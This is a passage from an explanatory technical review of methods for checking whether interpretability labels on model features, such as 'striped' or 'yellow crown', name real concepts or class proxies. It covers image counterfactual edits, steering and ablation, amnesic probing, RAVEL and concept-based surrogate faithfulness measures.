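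A larger dictionary has room for more features that each cover a single species or a few similar ones. Such features can match an attribute well without responding to it, which could produce this pattern. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation. Alternatively, a larger dictionary might split the attribute among more features than the group of three can include.

Not every kind of dictionary showed this pattern. On CUB, the matching and perturbation scores rose and fell together in two of the other kinds, and the perturbation score stayed fairly stable in the fourth. On synCOCO, the largest dictionaries of three of the four kinds responded less to edits, although their matching scores held steady or improved. The declines were mostly smaller with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend using moderately sized dictionaries and reporting both scores.

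They also ran the tests on an untrained dictionary and on random activations. The matching score dropped clearly in both cases, and the perturbation score fell to almost zero, which shows that the edits don't produce a positive score by themselves. Some existing measures did much worse. One, which rates the similarity of the images that activate a feature, hardly changed. Another, which measures how well the dictionary preserves each image's neighbours, was higher without training.

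Klotz and colleagues also checked attributes that the editor was not supposed to change. The feature groups for these attributes switched on or off in about 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They consider these rates low, but 21% is high for a test meant to change only one attribute. Some of these switches may be harmless, because groups can share features. A feature for yellow could belong to both "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", so changing the crown would affect both groups.

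### Edits that change more than one thing

If an editor changes more than the intended attribute, a class proxy can look like a concept detector. The "striped" score from earlier depends on stripes for 0.2 and on species for 0.8. Suppose an editor adds stripes to a horse but also gives it a zebra's mane and muzzle, which raises the species part halfway. The score then increases by $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$, instead of the 0.2 that stripes alone would add.

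An image generator asked to change one attribute is likely to change others too, because it learns from pictures in which those attributes occur together. According to *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), an editor given only a text prompt has to infer what else should change from correlations in its training data, so even minor edits can have spurious effects. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator asked to add a bicycle might also add cars. Labelling agents have the same problem when they edit images to test the label they have given a feature.

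*Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) could be increased in 240 chest X-rays without changing 14 other findings, such as an enlarged heart. An ordinary guided editor raised the effusion score steadily but also changed the other findings, and those most closely associated with effusion tended to change most. When Zhou penalised these changes, the median drift in the other findings fell from 0.46 to 0.20, and the effusion score rose almost as steadily as before.

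The improvement is less certain than these figures suggest. The same classifier guided the editor and measured the drift, so the penalty directly targeted the measure. The classifier may also rely on proxies. If its "enlarged heart" score partly depends on effusion, changing the effusion will count as drift even when the heart in the picture stays the same. The scale is also unclear. Zhou defines drift as an average change in probability, which can't exceed 1, but reports values up to 1.55 for another editor. Two radiology trainees' judgements of severity matched the intended order somewhat better for the penalised editor (a rank correlation of 0.61 against 0.47), but the confidence intervals overlap.

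Another check is to measure where the picture changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) outlines the object to be edited and requires changes in more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside it. This detects when an editor redraws the whole scene. It can't detect a change of beak shape that comes with a change of beak colour, because both are inside the outline.

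Manual checks find many remaining errors. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a manual audit of 141 examples, in which the edit and its description were both correct in 124 (88%). For synCOCO, Klotz and colleagues rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. They reviewed every synCOCO pair they kept, but for synCUB they reviewed only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged, and they estimate that roughly 10% of the others are faulty.

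### Pictures unlike the training data

A real concept detector might fail on an edited bird because the picture looks unusual. Klotz and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on real photographs to help check their edits, and the classifiers' F1 for CUB attributes fell from 0.58 on real photographs to 0.42 on synthetic ones. They attribute the drop to the difference between the two kinds of picture, but it could also mean that the classifiers relied on the species.

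How the two pictures in a pair are made can affect the result, even when the change is simple. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers, so they knew its true effect on a classifier. When the object appeared in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers, the true effect was 0.69. Comparing two generated pictures, one with the object and one without, gave an estimate of 0.65. Comparing a real picture with a generated version gave only 0.35.

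They recommend two checks on the generator. The first is to change something that must have a large effect, such as the digit in a digit classifier. The second is to change something that should have no effect, and they used a made-up label assigned to images at random. Their generator passed both, with an effect of 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 for the digit and 0.003 for the made-up label. But the second check is too easy, because a random label isn't correlated with anything else in the images and so can't reveal a generator that adds a mane whenever it adds stripes.

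SUB's discarded pictures could provide a better check. If a model detects spots on the generated brown thrasher but not on the generated cardinal, the style of the pictures is unlikely to be why it missed them on the cardinal. One could also "edit" a blue jay to have a blue crown, which it already has. Nothing relevant should change, so any change in the scores would come from the generator.

### Concepts that cannot change alone

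The causal concept effect assumes that someone can change one concept and leave all the others as they were. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption may fail when concepts exclude each other. It also fails when a concept is part of what defines the class, as having three sides is for a triangle.

A less obvious case is two closely related gulls that differ mainly in the shade of their backs. Darkening the back of the lighter one turns it into a picture of the other, so a species lookup would change its prediction in the right direction and pass the test. Edits are more informative when they produce a combination that no species in the dataset has, like the blue jay with a yellow crown. Those pictures are also the hardest to generate and look the least like the training data.

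### Pairing real photographs

One can avoid generators by looking for real photographs that are nearly counterfactual pairs. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, did this for changes such as clean to dirty, separately for kitchens, carpets and other kinds of thing. Within each kind, they paired every clean picture with a dirty one so that the total distance between the paired activations was as small as possible:

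$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert e_k - e'_{\pi(k)} \rVert_2,$$

where $e_k$ and $e'_{\pi(k)}$ are the activations for the two pictures in a pair. This assumes that pictures with similar activations also agree in other respects. They may not, since dirty kitchens could also tend to be older or darker. Text is easier to match, although rewriting a prompt usually changes its phrasing too.

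Sonthalia and colleagues then checked whether the difference between clean and dirty pointed in a consistent direction. Across 46 vision models, the direction was consistent within one kind of thing in 99.5% of cases, but it carried over from one kind to another in only 51.8%. For dry to wet, the figures were 97.8% and 18.3%. The high figures alone are weak evidence, because any two groups of pictures with different averages would tend to show a consistent difference. The failures to carry over matter more for naming a direction. A direction found using only pictures of clean and dirty kitchens may not detect dirt on a carpet, and testing edits on a single class could miss this.

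### When the score does not change

Suppose we edit images of fifty blue jays to give them yellow crowns, and a "yellow crown" score stays low for all of them. If such edits raised the score 6% of the time or more, we would see this result less than 5% of the time, so the score rarely responds to them, if at all. This is evidence against the label only if people can see the yellow crowns and the score rises for generated images of birds that normally have them.

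The perturbation score counts only switches between active and inactive, so a feature whose activation falls from 5 to 1 counts as unchanged. The score also can't count a group as switching on if it was already active before the edit. For example, if the "yellow crown" group includes a general feature for yellow, a bird's yellow belly may already activate it. Comparing the raw activations would reveal changes that the score misses.

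A class prediction can also stay the same because other evidence still supports it. Ding and colleagues point out that a car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres and windscreen. So a model that still predicts "car" after someone removes the headlights may have been using them. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a face classifier that relied on both hair colour and sex. Changing only one of them put the two cues in conflict, and the decision had close to a 50% chance of changing.

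Once the headlights have been removed from a picture, a high "headlights" score is wrong, and so is an explanation that still mentions them. Ding and colleagues edited the evidence that vision-language models had cited for their answers, then asked the same questions again. In one example, a model cited the strings of a racket, and still cited them after an edit had replaced them with a solid surface. The best of six models gave an answer and an explanation that both fitted the edited picture in 60% of cases.

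A score that convincingly fails to respond when the yellow crown is edited might still follow the background or the bird's general shape rather than the species. The reverse edit, which keeps the yellow crown and changes the species, can help distinguish these cases. If the score changes with the species and not with the crown, "class proxy" is a much safer description.

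## Does changing a feature inside the model show what it detects?

Editing a photograph tests what raises a feature's activation. Researchers can also keep the photograph the same, change the activation inside the network, and see how the answer changes. They call this steering when they strengthen a feature or add a direction, and ablation when they remove one. These interventions test how a feature affects the answer, which may not match what activates it.

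### What activates a feature and what it does

A dictionary feature has two sets of weights. The autoencoder's encoder determines how active the feature is for a given input, and its decoder holds the vector $w_k$ that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. To multiply the activation $z_k$ by a factor $\gamma$, one changes the network's activations to

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k.$$

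With $\gamma = 0$ the feature's contribution disappears, and with $\gamma = 2$ it doubles. The later layers receive only the change along $w_k$, regardless of what made the feature active. A feature could be active exactly when stripes are visible and still have a decoder vector that points partly towards the zebra mean. The label "striped" would then correctly describe what activates the feature but leave out part of its effect on the later layers.

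Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turned the changed activations back into pictures to show such effects. The images that most strongly activated one bird feature showed pale tails, but the feature might also have responded to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. When they strengthened the feature, the tail in the picture turned bright white.

They then tested whether these pictures help to explain features in general. A language model had to choose which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. For CUB features from DINOv3, it was right 59.0% of the time with a written description and 64.3% with the examples that activated the feature most. Adding examples with low activation raised this to 70.3%, and adding the steered pictures as well raised it to 71.4%. The steered pictures added much less than the low-activation examples, but they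 improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model.

### Why a rising "zebra" output proves little

Suppose someone adds a "striped" direction to the activations and the zebra output rises. A zebra direction would have the same effect, and so would one for hooves if the network uses hooves to recognise zebras. The other outputs help to tell these apart. If $e_k$ is the change in the output for class $k$, the effect on striped animals compared with plain ones is

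$$E_{\text{stripes}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(e_{\text{zebra}} + e_{\text{tiger}} - e_{\text{horse}} - e_{\text{lion}}\big).$$

The effect on hoofed animals, $E_{\text{hooves}}$, compares zebras and horses with tigers and lions in the same way. The table shows the changes, up to a common scale factor, for a network whose four class means are equally spaced.

| Direction added | Zebra | Tiger | Horse | Lion | $E_{\text{stripes}}$ | $E_{\text{hooves}}$ |
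|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, if the network uses them | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zebra | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hooves, if the network uses them | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra and tiger means combined | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A stripe direction should therefore raise the outputs for all striped animals without changing how the model compares animals by their hooves. This test rules out the zebra direction, but not a mixture of the zebra and tiger means, which has exactly the same effects as a stripe direction.

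One can test for the mixture by building the direction from zebras and horses only, then measuring how it changes the tiger and lion outputs. If the direction is just the zebra mean minus the horse mean, it changes both outputs equally. If it contains stripes and the network uses them, the tiger output should rise relative to the lion output. Real class means are not equally spaced, so the test is worth repeating with other pairs of animals.

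### Erasing a property and erasing random directions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it. They worked with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the direction $w$ that the classifier uses: $\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$. A property with several labels has several such directions.
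3. Train a new classifier on what is left and remove its directions too. Stop when a classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from the altered activations and measure its accuracy.
5. Repeat the measurement after removing equally many random directions.

In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

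| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
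| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, yet erasing that information did not harm the model's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing phrase boundaries did slightly more damage than random removal, so the model may use them a little in that setting.

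The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves very little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

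Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got clearer results with mean projection, which removes one direction per label, calculated as the label's mean activation minus the mean of all other activations. Removing the directions for all 45 parts of speech lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions lowered it only to 93.9%. LEACE, a method designed to remove all linear information about a property, lowered it to 71.0%. When they supplied the correct labels again and trained the model to use them, accuracy recovered to about 97% with either method.

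Comparing a concept direction with random directions would not reveal that it is only a proxy for class. Suppose an animal classifier recognises only species, the mean activations for each species are equally spaced, and each output measures how far the activations lie along that species' mean. Erasing the "striped" direction, which separates zebras and tigers from horses and lions, would halve the zebra output's lead over the next class for a typical zebra photograph. Erasing a random direction in a layer with hundreds of neurons would hardly change that lead. The "striped" direction would therefore pass the test even though the network never used stripes.

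Erasing "hoofed" would also halve the lead, so random groupings of classes are a better comparison than random directions, as they are for probes. Supplying the correct concept labels again would not help, because those labels also reveal which group the species belongs to.

### Changing a city's continent but not its language

An intervention can also replace a property instead of removing it. Barez and colleagues explain that erasing information shows what happens without it, while swapping in activations from another input tests whether that information is enough to produce the behaviour.

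Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, used swaps to test whether a direction changes one attribute without changing others. Suppose they want to test a "continent" direction in a language model:

1. Give the model "Paris is in the continent of".
2. Set the direction to the value it has when the model reads "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Make the same swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

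The share of successful changes is called Cause, and the share of other attributes that stay the same is called Iso. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The city data has 3,552 names and six attributes, including country, language and time zone. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, mostly on questions it answered correctly, and kept the names for testing separate from those for training.

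Replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%, since it tends to change every attribute at once. Features from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%, slightly worse than a feature that did nothing, which would score about 50% (a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1). The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which can change answers by itself, may explain some of that shortfall. The best method scored 60.1%. It learns its directions from the swaps, with a reward for changing the right attribute and a penalty for changing others.

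No method separated country from language, or latitude from longitude, although language and continent were separable. A direction can have a low Iso score even when its name is right. If a model derives the continent from the country, changing France to Japan should also change Europe to Asia, but the test counts that as a side effect. The score is easiest to interpret for attributes that do not imply each other.

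### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Sometimes the training data give no way to tell two properties apart. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using a small language model's activations for short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman.

They estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set each dictionary feature to zero. For a feature with activation $a$ and an output $m$, the simplest estimate is $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$. They used a more accurate version that averages the slope over several steps. A person then inspected the most influential features and zeroed those that seemed to be about gender. They called this procedure SHIFT.

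The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that followed only gender would therefore get 50% of the professions right, and its answers would match gender 100% of the time.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
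| Gender features set to zero | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, with the classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is good evidence that the features' names are accurate as a group. If the features had mainly followed profession, setting them to zero would have made the classifier worse at recognising professions. But the experiment does not test each name separately, so a few mislabelled features could have gone unnoticed.

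Later researchers have mostly used the experiment to compare methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the influential features with a sparse linear classifier and gets similar accuracy on three language models, with fewer features and less computing time. It still relies on people to identify the gender features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaces human judgement with an automatic search for features that affect gender accuracy on the balanced data. This can improve the classifier, but it no longer tests whether the features' names are accurate, because the search doesn't use them.

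### Correcting a score that contains the species

Correcting a score in a concept bottleneck model is also an intervention. It replaces the score from $g$, so the new answer depends on how $f$ uses the corrected value and the remaining scores. That answer does not directly show what the original score responded to.

If the score contained information about the species, even an accurate correction can make the model misidentify the bird. In the earlier gull example, "white head" scored 0.95 for herring gulls and 0.85 for ring-billed gulls. A ring-billed gull does have a white head, but setting its score to 1 would make the model classify it as a herring gull.

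Shin and colleagues tested corrections on SkinCon, a set of skin disease images with expert labels, and found that correcting concepts increased the average diagnosis error for jointly and sequentially trained models. They suspect that leakage and a concept list that leaves out too much both contributed.

On CUB, corrections looked much more successful. Shin and colleagues halved the species error by correcting the 12 concepts the model was least certain about. When they chose concepts at random, they needed 43. Correcting all 112 reduced the error to zero. But the corrections used class-level labels, so correcting every concept in effect tells the model the bird's species.

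Espinosa Zarlenga shows that a successful correction can reveal little about $g$. Some leaky models trained on 22 CUB concepts improved under user correction only after retraining with the extra class loss, which teaches $f$ to use correct concept values. The same loss also worked on an ordinary network that was not trained to predict concepts. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga set 22 of its neurons to the true concept labels and penalised wrong species predictions. Users could then improve the network's predictions by setting those neurons. Without intervention, the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of about 0.81, well below the 0.94 of a normal bottleneck.

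Corrections are more informative for birds that differ from the standard description of their species. For the white-bellied black terns, for example, the true correction could lead the model to predict the wrong species.

### Can the concepts reproduce the model's output?

A list of concepts may contain good names and still leave out most of what determines the answer. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested this for methods that find concept directions automatically. Such a method gives each class $i$ a few concepts and an importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ for each. Kumar and Ahuja predict the model's output by adding up the concept scores $c_{i,k}(h)$, weighted by importance:

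$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}(h).$$

A surrogate is a simple stand-in for the model. Its outputs are compared with the model's for every class, both directly and after conversion to probabilities. The probability comparison gives an error from 0 to 1, where 0 means the probabilities are identical.

They also checked whether this measure and two earlier ones give worse scores to worse explanations. They started with an exact explanation, which used the weights of the model's last layer, then replaced its importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts too. The table shows the error in the probabilities for surrogates from two earlier methods, ConceptSHAP and ICE, and for the new one.

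| Explanation | ConceptSHAP | ICE | Kumar and Ahuja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

The ConceptSHAP surrogate did best with random concepts. It trains an extra network with about a million parameters, which can apparently recover the right answer from arbitrary directions. The ICE surrogate detected random concepts but not random importances, because it doesn't use them.

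Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on an image classifier, with five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195, and the others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. One method with an error of 0.426 still predicted the model's top class 99.4% of the time, so a method can match the top class and still differ greatly elsewhere. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but there is no agreed cutoff for faithfulness, and five concepts per class will always lose some information.

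A low error also doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly. The exact explanation in the check has one direction per class, taken from the classifier itself. If someone called the zebra direction "striped" and the horse direction "hoofed", the error would still be zero. The measure applies only to the last layer, where the outputs are a weighted sum of the activations.

### Activations that no real input would produce

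The later layers of a network learn from activations that real inputs produce. Changing a feature by a large amount, or setting it to zero, can create a combination of activations those layers have never received, and the model's answer may then change for reasons unrelated to the concept. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, found that scores based on deleting concepts depended on the deletion method. They expect the problem to be milder just before the last layer, where the output is linear.

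Pushing the activations by the same amount in a random direction helps separate the effect of a chosen direction from general damage. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) describes this comparison in an image generator trained to stop drawing cats. The researchers pushed the activations along a direction that brought cats back, while prompting the generator for trucks. This damaged the trucks as much as a random push did, but only the cat direction added cats, in five of 40 pictures. With prompts for dogs, the cat direction removed the dog and added a cat, while the random push did neither. The researchers had built the direction using dogs as the contrast, so it probably contained "not a dog" as well as "cat".

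Steering doesn't always change a feature's activation in the intended direction. Gu and colleagues found that it did in 87.0% of cases for features of the whole image, but in only 64.4% for features of small patches, where 50% would be chance.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) keep edits within the normal range by moving each activation in small steps, only in directions in which similar real activations vary. They tried to erase gender from 13 language models' activations for biographies while keeping the profession readable. When they allowed profession accuracy to fall by up to 5 points, a new probe could do no better than chance on gender for 12 of the models, compared with none for the strongest earlier method.

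That result is surprising if some professions in the sample were mostly male and others mostly female. A probe that can recover the profession could then predict the gender from it, as a class lookup does. The new probe may have missed some of the remaining information. Avitan and colleagues also measured only what probes could recover, not how the edits would change the models' answers.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

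The network may contain other copies of the same information. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the profession experiment with dictionaries that combine eight autoencoders, and sets the 20 features most related to gender to zero. This worked less well than with a single autoencoder when the researchers had trained the eight separately. They suggest that the combined dictionary contained more than 20 similar gender features, so some stayed active. Training each new autoencoder on what the previous ones had missed worked better.

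The network may also detect the concept without using it for the task. A bird classifier could have a feature that responds to open beaks, whatever the species. Because an open beak is little help in identifying the species, removing the feature might change none of the classifier's answers, even though "open beak" is the right name. To test that name, one would have to edit the photograph to open or close the beak and see whether the feature's response changes.
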